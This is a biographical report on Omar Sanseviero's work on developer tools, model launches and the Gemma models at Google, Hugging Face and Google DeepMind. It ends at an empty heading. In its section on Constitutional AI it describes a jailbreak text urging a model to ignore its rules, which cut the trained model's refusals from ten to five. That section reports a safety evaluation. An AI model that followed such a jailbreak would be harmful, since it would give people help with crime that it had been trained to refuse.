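# Omar Sanseviero's career at Google, Hugging Face and Google DeepMind

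## Education, teaching and first engineering work at Google, to 2021

Omar Sanseviero is a machine-learning engineer who has spent most of his career helping other programmers to use AI models. He led platform and community work at Hugging Face, whose website is the main place where people share such models. He then moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he led developer experience. According to his Google Cloud speaker biography, *Omar Sanseviero*, he also worked there on launching models such as Gemini and Gemma. His career is of interest because he moved from the main distributor of freely downloadable models to a company that makes them.

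An AI model is, in practice, a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and adapt, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Google's Gemma models are open-weight. Google keeps the weights of Gemini, its main model family, and developers use those models by sending requests to Google's servers. People in the field often use "open models" or "open source" to mean roughly the same thing as "open-weight", although a strict reading of "open source" would require more than the weights.

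Hugging Face runs the Hugging Face Hub, a website where people publish and download models, datasets and demos. Each has its own repository, a folder with a public page and a history of changes. Programmers can download a model with a few lines of code. The company also maintains free software libraries for loading and training models. It makes money from computing power and business services, according to the introduction to DX.Tips' *[DX @ HuggingFace] Decentralizing DevRel*, a 2024 interview with Sanseviero.

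Much of his later work falls under developer relations, or DevRel, which means helping outside developers use a company's tools and passing their feedback to the company. The work can include writing a guide to a new model, fixing the code that connects it to a popular library, and telling the product team where users got stuck. Sanseviero told DX.Tips that some companies place DevRel in marketing and others in the teams that bring in revenue, while Hugging Face treated it mainly as engineering. Rupert (2026), in *I wish you the best in the Offline*, relayed a more negative view from a colleague who had quit the field, describing DevRel as "a demanding job with mushy metrics" that fits neither product nor marketing.

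### Education

Sanseviero says on his website that he lived in Peru for nine years, Panama for two and Mexico for twelve, and that he lives in Zurich. The site confirms his employers and where he interned, but doesn't list his degrees. This section takes those, and most of the dates before 2021, from Stackforce's *Omar Sanseviero*, a copy of his professional profile on a site that collects such profiles.

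Stackforce lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology from Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private Mexican university, from 2014 to 2018. It also lists a "Bachelor's Degree" in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, starting and ending in January 2017. That label is almost certainly wrong, because Sanseviero was midway through his degree in Mexico and could not have earned a second one in a month. Nearly every date in the education list falls in January, which suggests that the site had only the years and added the month. He probably studied at Berkeley for part of 2017, perhaps as a visiting or exchange student for a semester, and most likely before August, when he started an internship near Seattle.

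The third entry is a master's degree in computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology, from January 2019 to December 2021. If the dates are right, he studied for it throughout his first full-time job, which he began in Zurich in June 2019, and during his first months at Hugging Face. Georgia Tech runs an online master's in computer science that many working engineers take. That would be the obvious way to study there from Switzerland, but Stackforce gives only the degree and its dates.

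### Teaching

Sanseviero was already teaching about a year into his first degree. In January 2015 he co-founded Fizcode, a platform that used projects to teach core computer science ideas to students in Latin America. The platform ran until mid-2016. In the summer of 2015 he also designed a course for complete beginners at Dev.F, a coding school in Mexico City. Students in the course built interactive websites and put them online.

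The following year, in a project with Microsoft for much younger pupils, he designed a curriculum for public elementary schools in Mexico around Kodu, a visual programming language in which children make simple games. He travelled to several cities, gave short workshops to teachers and explained to school heads why the subject was worth their time. According to Stackforce, which gives no number of schools or pupils, some schools then ran the curriculum in a summer programme.

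He moved from web development to machine learning around the start of 2017. According to Stackforce, he taught a web course at Tecnológico de Monterrey's Santa Fe campus from August to November 2016, covering both browser and server code. From February 2017 to May 2018 he mentored AI students at Udacity, an online course company, reviewing their code and answering questions in a forum used by hundreds of students. The syllabus was broad and, by present standards, old-fashioned. It included game-playing programs, search, planning and hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that infer a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from signals a machine can measure.

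*Resources & Engagements*, a page on Sanseviero's own site, also lists a machine-learning course for economists in Mexico City and a practical deep-learning course at Tecnológico de Monterrey, where he was still an undergraduate for at least part of that time. The page dates all this teaching to 2017 and 2018, including an "immersive" web-development course that Stackforce appears to date to 2016. He may have taught it twice, or one of the dates may be wrong. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason to treat the exact months in this part of his life as approximate.

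In January 2018 he co-founded AI Learners, which EuroPython's *Omar Sanseviero*, a 2022 conference biography, describes as a Spanish-speaking community for people who want to learn about AI. It was open to people at any level and held monthly meetups in the Mexico City area, with talks and workshops on machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. According to Stackforce, he was involved until January 2024, more than four years after he had moved to Zurich, but it is unclear how much he did from there. The biographies don't name his co-founders or say how many people attended, so it is hard to judge the group's size or his share of the work.

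apidays' *Omar Sanseviero*, a biography in the first person from his Hugging Face years, claims more than six years of experience in education. Counting from Fizcode in January 2015, six years leads to early 2021, so the figure holds up as a span of time. It would be a mistake to read it as six years of full-time teaching. The course at Dev.F took a month, the Kodu project two, and nearly everything else ran beside a degree or a job.

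### Two internships at Google

His first work in the software industry was a remote internship in 2015 at OpenStudy, a website where students helped one another. He wrote scripts to analyse the data of more than a million users. He first worked at Google two years later. Conecta, his university's news site, reported in October 2020 that Google and Facebook were recruiting the university's computing students.

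From August to November 2017, he worked near Seattle on automated accessibility testing, which uses software to check a web page's code for features that shut out people with disabilities. Examples include an image without a text description, which a screen reader cannot describe to a blind user, and a button that works only with a mouse. Sanseviero connected an accessibility testing service to the system Google's engineers already used to test their web pages, and built a website that presented the results in readable form. Developers could then find many of these faults before a page reached the public.

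Stackforce credits the project with enabling automated accessibility tests for "thousands of Google's front-end developers". That figure counts the developers who could run the tests, but it doesn't show how many did or how many faults they fixed. Sources also differ slightly on which team he worked in, though both accounts could be true. AI Engineer's *Omar Sanseviero*, a 2026 speaker biography, says he interned with Google Cloud, while Stackforce says he worked closely with Cloud teams on tools for the whole company.

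Sanseviero's second internship, from June to August 2018 in Mountain View, California, was his first machine-learning work at Google. He worked on predicting which users would stop using a product (churn) for Google Assistant, which answers spoken and typed requests on phones and smart speakers. He first explored the data on users who had left. He then used TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, to build a pipeline that learned from the activity of millions of users. Finally, he built a service that other software could query to find out whether a given user was likely to leave.

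Suppose, for example, that someone asks the Assistant for the weather every morning in May but only twice in June. The pipeline turns this history into numbers, such as requests per week and days since the last request, and pairs them with whether the person was still using the Assistant in July. After training on many such pairs, the model can use a current user's recent numbers to estimate the probability that they will stop using it.

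The "millions of users" figure describes the amount of data and doesn't show how good the predictions were. An accuracy figure could also mislead. If 5 users in 100 leave in a given month, a model that predicts that nobody will leave is right 95 per cent of the time but is useless because it finds none of the 5. The more important measures are how many of the 5 a model finds and how many of the other 95 it wrongly flags. Neither number is public, nor is what Google did with the service after the summer.

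### Google Assistant in Zurich

Sanseviero worked as a software engineer on the Google Assistant team in Zurich from June 2019 to April 2021. According to Stackforce, he worked on distributed pipelines for feature extraction, infrastructure for deploying models, and model development and quality, including data cleaning and analysis.

When someone speaks that sentence, one piece of software turns the sound into text, and a model then works out that the person wants a timer for ten minutes. The model uses features, which are numbers that describe the request, such as which words it contains, what language the device uses and whether a timer is already running. Feature extraction produces those numbers from raw records. It takes an instant for one request, but training requires it for an enormous number of past requests, so a distributed pipeline divides the records among many machines and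 collects the results. Engineers have to make sure that the pipeline and the live product compute each feature in the same way. Otherwise, the model receives inputs unlike those it learned from, and its answers get worse without any error message.

Deployment means putting the trained model where it can receive real requests. The timer has to start almost at once, so the model must respond in a fraction of a second, even at busy hours. Engineers also want to try a new version on a few users first and quickly restore the old one if the new one has problems.

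Quality work starts with failures. For example, the Assistant might transcribe a request for a timer correctly but reply with the time of day. An engineer collects similar mistakes and may find that some training examples are mislabeled, with timer requests labeled as questions about the time. Correcting the labels and retraining the model may fix the problem. The engineer then has to test the new model on requests it has never seen and on those the old model handled well, because fixing one error often causes others.

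Sanseviero says he built models and infrastructure that "power multiple features in Google Assistant", but he does not name the features. Many teams worked on the Assistant, and it had been on the market for three years when he arrived in Zurich, so there is no basis for crediting him with any part of it that a user would recognise. There is a clearer record of what he personally made during his short internships.

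Only some accounts mention that Sanseviero worked on on-device language models, which run on the phone or speaker itself without calling a server. AbeBooks' *Omar Sanseviero*, an author biography on a bookseller's site, includes this work, but Stackforce's longer list of his tasks in Zurich leaves it out. A language model in an assistant of that period was much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. A typical use was to judge which of two similar-sounding phrases a person had more probably said, such as "a timer for ten minutes" or "a timer four ten minutes". Running the model on the device avoids the trip to a server and keeps it working without a connection, but it has to fit into little memory. The claim is plausible, but the biography dates from a time when Sanseviero was leading teams on mobile machine learning at Hugging Face, and people tend to pick out past work that suits their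 present job.

He also worked with the team behind TensorFlow Graphics, an extension of TensorFlow for three-dimensional images. With it, a model can learn by guessing an object's shape and position, rendering the guess as a picture, comparing the picture with a photograph and correcting itself. EuroPython's biography describes him as a software engineer on that team, but his own website is more exact and calls the role "a short stint as a 20% Product Manager". It was his first product role at Google. Under Google's "20%" custom, employees may spend about one day a week on a project outside their main job. A product manager decides what a product should do and for whom, and leaves most of the code to others.

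Sanseviero left Google somewhat wary of metrics. In the 2024 interview with DX.Tips, he said he had seen the harm of "measuring too much too early" at Google and in start-ups. He argued that a metric is an imperfect stand-in for usefulness, and that people can learn to raise it for the sake of a performance review without helping users. For instance, a voice assistant team that counts completed requests could improve its score by having the software guess what users mean instead of asking. Sanseviero gave no example himself and did not say which teams he had in mind.

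### What recurs later

Several of Sanseviero's interests from these years recur later in his career. Teaching is the most continuous, and his Hugging Face profile page, *Omar Sanseviero*, still lists "education" among his interests, alongside on-device machine learning and 3D. Another is building tools for other engineers. The accessibility project served Google employees who wrote web pages, and the projects he chose to display on his GitHub page, *osanseviero*, include the official Python client for the Hugging Face Hub, which programmers use to upload and download models from their own code. Many people have contributed to that client, so its place on his page is better evidence of what he cared about than of what code he wrote.

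Google later worked on on-device language models at a much larger scale. In *On-device small language models with multimodality, RAG, and Function Calling*, Sherwood, Chan and colleagues (2025) announced support for more than a dozen small language models in Google's tools for phones and browsers, including Gemma 3n, which accepts text, images, video and sound. Google hosted the collection on Hugging Face. By then Sanseviero had returned to Google and was working on Gemma.

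Sanseviero's early work doesn't by itself explain his later work with open-weight models, since many engineers have taught or built parts of voice assistants without moving into that field. As far as the record shows, nothing he did at Google before 2021 involved releasing a model to the public. That work began with his next job, at Hugging Face, in May 2021.

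## Platform and community work at Hugging Face, 2021 to 2024

Sanseviero joined Hugging Face in May 2021 as a machine-learning engineer and, according to Stackforce, left in October 2024 as head of platform and community. When he spoke at QCon London, a software conference, in April 2022, its speaker page still listed him as a machine-learning engineer, on the open-source team. An undated biography from the Chatbot Summit lists him as "Machine Learning Engineering Lead", in charge of engineering and developer advocacy. It probably dates from spring 2023 or later, because it mentions over 200,000 models on the Hub, which had just over 150,000 in April 2023, according to TWIML AI Podcast's *Open Source Generative AI at Hugging Face with Jeff Boudier* (2023).

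On his website, Sanseviero lists connections he built between the Hub and other groups' libraries, such as spaCy, which analyses text, and Sentence Transformers, which turns sentences into numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. The spaCy connection lets someone who has trained a model publish it on the Hub, where others can load it by name.

### "Chief Llama Officer"

By 2024 he was calling himself "Chief Llama Officer". When DX.Tips asked him what the job involved, he answered "Memes!" and then suggested that another company might call it "Head of Platform and Community". It is unclear when he first used the title. The earliest use that can be roughly dated is on his own website, in a text that mentions more than 400,000 Spaces and so probably comes from early 2024, but he may well have used it as a joke before that.

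Sanseviero does not explain the llama in the title on his site or in the interview. It may refer to Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, which first appeared in February 2023. The dates allow this, and he spent a good deal of his time on Llama launches. But the joke may have nothing to do with Meta, as he had lived for nine years in Peru, where llamas are a national symbol.

Sanseviero's job combined management with technical work. He directed the developer advocacy engineers, a team for on-device models, a "Moonshot Factory" for more speculative projects, and Argilla, a newly acquired company whose tools help people build datasets. His teams worked on subjects including healthcare, computer games and art. Hugging Face had about 215 employees, who held few meetings and discussed most things in writing on Slack and GitHub. He said this left leaders time to do technical work of their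 own.

### Working without quarterly goals

Because Hugging Face's users were engineers and researchers, Sanseviero wanted his DevRel staff to do the same kind of work as those users. They might spend a day getting a training script to run, or finding out why a model gave worse answers after quantization, which stores its parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Staff outside the team had to do some DevRel work too, and whoever built a feature also wrote the blog post about it, answered questions and tried to get people to use it.

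That last rule was more company policy than Sanseviero's own invention. In *Why the Future of Machine Learning is Open Source* (2023), an episode of the No Priors podcast, chief executive Clem Delangue explained why every employee was responsible for building the community. Sanseviero's more distinctive contribution was creating and expanding the specialist teams.

His two main measures of success were the number of repositories on the Hub and how much people used it while logged in. Revenue was not the primary goal. Each member of the team also agreed on measures for their own field, preferably downloads or installations. GitHub stars, likes and video views counted for less, since people can like a project without running it.

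His own objection that people can game a metric applies to these measures. Anyone can create an empty repository in seconds, and a script can create thousands. Logged-in use is harder to inflate, but he gave no figures for it. He also accepted that some good work takes too long to show up in such measures. His example was a project to translate Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, into Spanish. The project followed two years of making contacts among Spanish speakers, an audience he already knew from AI Learners. It brought together Argilla, the Colombian online school Platzi and many volunteers.

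Unlike many technology companies, Hugging Face did not set formal quarterly targets, known as OKRs (objectives and key results). Sanseviero's explanation was that this let his staff respond quickly. When Google added Gemini Nano, a small on-device model, to its Chrome browser, they could drop what they were doing, work out how to run it and publish instructions. He acknowledged that changing priorities made it hard to plan or stay focused, and that new colleagues could struggle to learn what the company expected of them and some might turn out to be a poor fit.

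To decide what deserved more effort, he borrowed an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program must divide its attempts between actions that have already worked well (exploitation) and actions it knows little about (exploration). In one simple scheme, it picks an action at random with a small probability, written ε, and otherwise repeats the best one so far. Sanseviero applied this idea by trying a small project or announcement first and committing more people only if the response was good. He added that his ε varied and that projects often returned to exploration later.

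The method depends on being willing to stop work that doesn't find an audience. Sanseviero thought that spending days on a video for a few hundred views was rarely worthwhile, unless it reached a very valuable audience. He admitted it was sad to spend weeks on a library that nobody adopted, but thought it worse to keep pushing it. He was also sceptical about conference travel. His staff travelled a lot, but he wanted them to arrive with a concrete goal, because he thought the connections people made there usually mattered more than the talks.

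Sanseviero told the interviewer swyx that Vaibhav Srivastav, who was hired to work on audio, had been the safer of two hires. Swyx had assumed he was the gamble, since audio presumably earned Hugging Face less than language or image models. By 2022 several groups had released open-source speech libraries, and new research models such as OpenAI's Whisper were appearing. Hugging Face had also run community events with free computing power, where people fine-tuned speech recognition models for their own languages. An engineer on the open-source team was already working on audio. Srivastav had studied it for a master's degree and had taken part in some of the company's projects.

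The riskier hire was an artist-minded engineer known as Poli, who joined to make machine learning for art "as accessible and open source as possible". The field had barely any audience at the time, and the excitement over Stable Diffusion, the image generator released in August 2022, had not yet begun. But early image models looked promising, and Poli already used Spaces heavily and had ideas for improving it.

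Both hires worked out, and swyx asked about audio because Srivastav had become well known. Sanseviero did not name a person or field that the company had tried and given up on, so the case is better evidence of how he reasoned than of how often his reasoning worked.

### How a model release worked

Much of his technical work went into launches, in which Hugging Face prepared another company's model for use on the day of its release. For example, when Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Sanseviero wrote Hugging Face's launch post with Philipp Schmid, Pedro Cuenca and Lewis Tunstall.

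Hugging Face had its software ready on the day Meta announced the model, so it almost certainly had early access to the model or at least its technical details. Staff at Google and Hugging Face worked together for several months before the launch of the first Gemma models in February 2024.

Model weights are of little use without code that specifies how they fit together, including how many layers the model has and what each one computes. Engineers next added that code to Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, and converted the weights into its format. According to *Llama 2 来袭*, the Chinese version of Hugging Face's launch post, Llama 2 came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size had a base model, which continues a text, and a chat model. Hugging Face offered all six models in both Meta's original format and its own, making twelve entries on the Hub.

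Testing matters because, as with the Assistant's features, a mistake can make a model's answers worse without any error message. *Welcome Llama 3*, Hugging Face's launch post for Meta's next generation of models in April 2024, gives two examples. The chat models had been trained on conversations with special markers around each message, and developers had to reproduce those markers exactly. The software also had to watch for two different end markers, or the model might keep generating text after finishing its answer. The team also tried out quantized versions. The smaller Llama 3 model needed about 16 gigabytes of memory in its normal form and about 7 with 4-bit parameters, which many home computers could handle. The team wrote that it had not had time before the launch for extensive tests of the settings that control how the model picks its words.

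The team also prepared a demo that let people try the model in a browser, and a page for each model with its description and licence. Llama 2's licence allowed commercial use but was not a standard open-source licence. On the page carrying Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, visitors had to share their contact details with Meta before downloading the model. The launch post included sample code for running the model and for fine-tuning it, which means training it further on one's own data. In the Llama 3 example, fine-tuning the smaller model took about four hours on a single graphics processor.

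Finally, Hugging Face connected the model to its hosting service, Inference Endpoints, for customers who did not want to run it on their own machines. This helps explain why the company put so much work into somebody else's free model. Every popular release gave people a reason to visit the Hub, and some of them would pay for computing power.

Sanseviero shared this work with many others. The Llama 3 post thanks sixteen people outside Meta by name, including Arthur Zucker and Lysandre Debut for library support. Srivastav, who had been hired to work on audio, helped debug quantization and the message format. Sanseviero recalled that people from all kinds of teams joined the Llama 2 work without any formal process, and he described his own role as working with partners throughout a release. He seems to have been a coordinator who also did technical work and wrote part of the explanation.

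Much of the procedure has since become routine. The 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* tells developers to give each variant its own repository, consider quantized copies, build a demo and run every code sample in a clean environment. It also includes instructions for a coding agent that can handle the upload.

### How fast the Hub and Spaces grew

In a mid-2024 interview with DX.Tips, Sanseviero said the Hub had 2.3 million repositories, up from 780,000 a year earlier. The number of Spaces, which host interactive demos on the Hub, had grown from 187,000 in June 2023 to 650,000.

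Spaces was the product most closely tied to his name. A developer uploads a short program, often written with the Gradio library, and anyone can then try the model in a browser. According to Stackforce, Sanseviero owned "the strategy for launching and scaling Spaces". His own site dates the launch to the end of 2022, which is a year too late. Hugging Face (2022) gave October 2021 as the launch date, and Hugging Face's *Showcase Your Projects in Spaces using Gradio* (2021), published on 5 October that year, already explained how to use the service. He probably mistyped the year. His site then describes two years of growth to more than 400,000 Spaces, which fits a launch in late 2021 much better.

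| Date | Number of Spaces | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | over 12,000 | Hugging Face |
| Probably spring 2023 or later | 50,000 | Chatbot Summit |
| June 2023 | 187,000 | DX.Tips |
| Mid-2024 | 650,000 | DX.Tips |

The models, datasets and demos counted in the Chatbot Summit biography total 285,000, far below the 780,000 repositories that Sanseviero gave for mid-2023. The most likely explanation is that his figures include private repositories and the conference's do not. A growth rate calculated by mixing the two sets of figures would therefore be misleading.

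Stackforce also credits him with "over 9% consistent weekly growth for 1.5 years", from 500 Spaces to more than 100,000. These figures are inconsistent. Growth of 9 per cent a week for 78 weeks would multiply the starting number by about 830, giving some 415,000 Spaces. Going from 500 to 100,000 in that time takes about 7 per cent a week.

The start and end points are probably right, and the rate is probably too high. Eighteen months from October 2021 ends in April 2023. If there were 100,000 Spaces at the start of April, growth of 7 per cent a week would have brought the total to about 184,000 nine weeks later, close to Sanseviero's figure for June. Growth may instead have been 9 per cent a week for only 14 months, which he rounded up. In either case, growth slowed to about 2.4 per cent a week over the following year, although many more Spaces were added.

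It is harder to say how much of this was due to Sanseviero. Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT appeared in the second half of 2022 and drew huge numbers of people to AI, many of whom would have looked for somewhere to try models regardless of what his teams did. Colleagues also found new places to show the demos, such as arXiv, the site where many scientists post their papers, which began linking to them from the papers' pages in November 2022. BERT, a language model from Google, had more than 200 demos by then, so a fair number of Spaces must have done much the same thing.

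### Evaluation, Constitutional AI and a book

Sanseviero also contributed to research, usually as one of many authors. He is listed eleventh of nineteen authors on *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues, 2022), which presented two tools for measuring how well models perform.

Researchers often calculated the same score in different ways. BLEU, for instance, rates a machine translation by how many short runs of words it shares with a human one. The result depends on how the software splits the text into words, so two teams can give the same translation different scores. Evaluate, a free library, offered more than 50 standard measures, each with a page on its proper use and pitfalls. It could also test whether the difference between two models was statistically significant. Its authors had sampled ten papers a year from a leading language-technology conference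 and found that such tests were becoming less common, even as papers reported more scores.

Evaluation on the Hub did the same work without any programming. A user chose a model, a dataset and a measure, and the service ran the test and proposed adding the result to the model's page. The model's owner could decline, but the proposal stayed public, so an owner could not entirely hide a bad score. In principle the service covered 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets. The paper on the service acknowledged that its measures mostly suited text, and English better than most languages. By 2026 Hugging Face's release checklist described a looser system. Owners record scores in files, anyone can propose more, and the scores no longer have to come from a single standard process.

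Many open-weight models would answer almost any request, including requests for help with crime. To address this, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), which Sanseviero wrote with six colleagues, showed how to apply Constitutional AI to models anyone could download. In this method, developed by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a model corrects its own answers according to written principles.

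If a model offered a plan for stealing a phone from a shop, for example, the researchers asked it to criticise the plan against a principle, such as whether it encourages crime, and then to rewrite its answer. They repeated this for about 42,600 prompts to produce pairs of bad and better answers. They trained a new model to imitate the better answers in half of the pairs, then used the other half for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the rejected one.

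To test safety, the team gave each model ten harmful requests. The model with constitutional training avoided a harmful answer all ten times, and a comparison model without it did so five times. When the researchers added a "jailbreak", a text that urges the model to ignore its rules, the scores fell to five and one. The second stage of training did not change any of these results. On a separate test of helpfulness, the constitutional data did not lower the score, and raised it slightly after the first stage, from about 6.25 to 6.38. The team thought this was probably because a fairly strong model had written the new answers.

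With only ten requests, a gap as wide as five against one would turn up by chance about one time in seven even if the two models were equally resistant to the jailbreak. The requests also came from the same collection as the training material, and the authors called this part of the work a "vibes based evaluation". The results suggest that the method worked on ordinary harmful requests, but they are weak evidence of how well it would hold up against a determined attacker.

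The post was more useful as a recipe, because it came with the code and data. Moodley and Kapros (2025) used both in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, a course project on the effect of different constitutions for which they had only a month of part-time work. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, another small experiment, took its harmful requests from the same dataset. The post's safety scores are now of historical interest, since they describe a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

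Sanseviero's last large project from these years was a book, *Hands-On Generative AI with Transformers and Diffusion Models*. He wrote it with Cuenca, Jonathan Whitaker and Apolinário Passos ("Poli"), whom he had hired to work on art. The book teaches programmers to use and adapt models that generate text and images. O'Reilly published it in late 2024, around the time he left Hugging Face.

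## Developer experience and the Gemma models at Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026

On 2 December 2024, a month or two after leaving Hugging Face, Sanseviero announced that he was joining Google to work on the Gemini API, Gemma, Colab and AI Studio. The Gemini API lets developers send requests to Gemini, AI Studio is a website for trying out Google's models, and Colab lets people write and run code in a browser on Google's machines. According to Stackforce, his work at Hugging Face had included a joint project with Colab.

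Stackforce lists Sanseviero at Google DeepMind from December 2024, first as a staff engineer, a senior grade, and from August 2025 as lead of AI developer experience. His team may not have belonged to Google DeepMind at the start, since people often use an employer's current name for their whole time there. He was there by May 2025, when Techeconomy's *Google's Gemma Hits 150 Million Downloads, But Licensing Limits Commercial Use* (2025) described him as a developer relations engineer at Google DeepMind.

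### His part in the Gemma work

Researchers at Google DeepMind design and train the Gemma models, while product managers decide what the models are for and how to bring them to market. Olivier Lacombe leads that strategy for Gemma and Gemini Nano, and led the launch of Gemma 4, according to Google Cloud's *Olivier Lacombe*. Sanseviero's job was to make sure that developers could use a model on the day it came out, and to explain how.

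The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) names him among its "core contributors", but this does not necessarily mean that he helped to train the model. The label evidently covers product and developer staff as well as researchers, since the list also includes Lacombe, as well as Ian Ballantyne and Gus Martins, who both work in developer relations.

His biography for RAISE Summit, a 2026 conference, goes further, crediting him with launching Gemini, Gemma, the Veo video models and the Nano Banana image models. It also describes him as "responsible for building developer products", including the Gemini API and AI Studio. Many engineers work on these products, so this probably means he shared the responsibility.

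The launches resembled those he had worked on at Hugging Face, except that his own employer was now releasing the model. The list he posted of groups involved in the Gemma 4 launch included Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Docker, Cloudflare and the makers of several programs for running models, such as llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM, according to Latent Space's *Gemma 4 crosses 2 million downloads* (2026). In a London talk about a week after the release, written up in AI Engineer's *Gemma, DeepMind's Family of Open Models* (2026), Sanseviero said the aim was to let people who already fine-tune models with Hugging Face's Transformers library keep doing so without having to switch to Keras, a library from Google.

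Despite this preparation, Latent Space relayed a complaint from a user of LM Studio, another program for running models at home, that Gemma 4 made random typing errors and sometimes failed to mark the end of its reasoning. Gemma 4 also has a pitfall much like the one in Llama 3. Its base and chat models end their output with different markers, so anyone fine-tuning a model has to add the right one to the training examples.

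### Gemma 3, Gemma 3n and EmbeddingGemma

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, three months after Sanseviero arrived, so much of the work on it must have come before he joined. The models ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In his London talk he called them the most capable open models of their time that could fit on a single consumer graphics card. He did not give the precision, which affects whether the largest model fits. That model takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, far more than such a card holds, but only about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the claim is plausible for a quantized copy.

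His clearest personal contribution from these years is the developer guide to Gemma 3n, a version of Gemma for phones and other small devices that came out in full in June 2025. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains the model's unusual design, which was the researchers' work, to programmers deciding whether to use it.

They described Gemma 3n as a nested model. It comes in two sizes, E2B and E4B, and the smaller sits inside the larger because the researchers trained both at once. A developer can download either, or cut a model of intermediate size from the larger one by narrowing some layers and skipping others. This would suit a phone with more than enough room for E2B but not quite enough for E4B. Google published a tool that showed which intermediate models performed best in its tests.

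The guide also covered speech. Gemma 3n turns each 160 milliseconds of sound into one unit of input, so a 30-second clip, the longest allowed at launch, becomes about 190 units. Sanseviero and Ballantyne wrote that this limit was not fundamental, since the part of the model that handles sound could process recordings of any length after further training, and they promised later versions for long streams. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 still gives a maximum of 30 seconds.

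Sanseviero is also credited as a contributor to EmbeddingGemma, a small model for search, although it is unclear what he did. The model turns a passage of text into a list of 768 numbers, so that a program can find passages with similar meanings even if they share no words. According to *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), it has 308 million parameters and ranked first among models with fewer than 500 million on a large multilingual test. Developers can shorten the list to save storage, but keeping only 128 numbers lowered the average score from 61.2 to 58.2. Gemini Embedding, which developers can use only through Google's servers, scored 68.4.

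### How per-layer embeddings save memory

The "E" in E2B stands for "effective" and refers to per-layer embeddings, a technique that Gemma 3n introduced and the small Gemma 4 models also use.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding. Most models do this once, before the first layer. In E2B, every layer also has its own small embedding for every token. *Gemma 4* (2026), a technical blog post on the architecture, gives the dimensions of these extra embeddings for the Gemma 4 version. Each of the 35 layers has 256 numbers for each of 262,144 tokens, which makes about 2.35 billion parameters in total.

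The model reads only a small part of the table for each token. For the token "timer", it reads 256 numbers for each of the 35 layers, or 8,960 in all. But for every token, it uses all the weights that do the main calculations, so those have to be in the fast memory of the accelerator, which is the graphics processor or a similar chip. The table can stay in the device's ordinary memory, or even in storage.

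Google DeepMind's model card lists 5.1 billion parameters for E2B, of which 2.3 billion are effective. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, this suggests that the other 2.8 billion parameters, or 2.8 gigabytes, can stay outside the accelerator's memory.

A popular explanation that Latent Space passed on slightly overstates the saving by treating all 2.8 billion parameters as embeddings. The technical report lists 2.34 billion in the per-layer table. Nearly all the rest belong to two components that convert pictures and sound into input for the model. These do ordinary calculations, and the accelerator needs them whenever the user sends a photograph or a recording. Per-layer embeddings therefore save about 2.3 gigabytes. Someone who works only with text can also leave out the other two components, which raises the total saving to 2.8 gigabytes.

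The estimate also leaves out everything the accelerator must hold besides the weights. The model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so memory use grows with the conversation. At 8 bits, 32,000 tokens require about 0.05 gigabytes for E2B and 1.1 gigabytes for the largest Gemma 4 model. The software that runs the model also takes up memory, and fine-tuning requires far more than ordinary use.

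The saving is lost if a program loads the whole file, including the table, onto the graphics processor. AI Engineer's account of the talk includes a llama.cpp setting that keeps the table in ordinary memory. Google estimates that loading all of E2B takes 5.7 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and 1.1 gigabytes in a mobile version that stores many parameters with only 2 or 4 bits.

### Gemma 4 and the change of licence

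Gemma 4 came out in early April 2026 in four sizes, and Google later added a fifth, with 12 billion parameters. The two smallest are for phones. The largest, with 31 billion parameters, gives the best answers. The other original model, 26B A4B, is built for speed. It has about 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, by running a few of its 128 specialised parts. The unused parts, unlike a per-layer table, have to stay in fast memory because they may be used for the next token.

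Google reported that the 31-billion-parameter model ranked third among open models on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. According to the technical report, seven open-weight entries ranked above it by 19 June, but all had at least 744 billion parameters, so Gemma still did very well for its size. It scored 1451 and the best Gemma 3 model scored 1366, a gap that means people would prefer the newer model's answer about 62 per cent of the time. Sanseviero treated the score as an imperfect guide to what people like in general conversation, and it is a poor measure of performance on long programming tasks.

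E2B did better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 37.5 per cent against 20.8, but worse on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, with 60.0 against 67.6. The technical report's claim that E2B "roughly matches" Gemma 3 therefore needs qualification. E2B also wrote out its reasoning before answering, which Gemma 3 was not trained to do, and this probably explains some of the gain in mathematics.

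For many companies the licence mattered as much as the scores. Google had released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which allowed commercial use but prohibited a list of uses. Anyone who passed on a model or a fine-tuned version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Google also reserved the right to restrict uses that it believed broke the terms. Techeconomy fairly described the licence in its headline as limiting commercial use.

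Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that most corporate lawyers know. A firm that fine-tunes the model to review contracts can sell the result on its own terms, provided that it includes the licence, keeps the existing notices and marks the files it changed. The firm also receives a licence to any of the contributors' patents that the model necessarily uses. The training data is still not public, and the technical report describes it only by broad categories such as web documents, code, images and audio.

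In London, Sanseviero told the audience that developers had been asking for a conventional licence. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, gives the same reason: "You gave us feedback, and we listened." Passing on such requests was part of his job, so he may well have helped make the case, though no account shows how much he influenced the decision.

### What the download figures count

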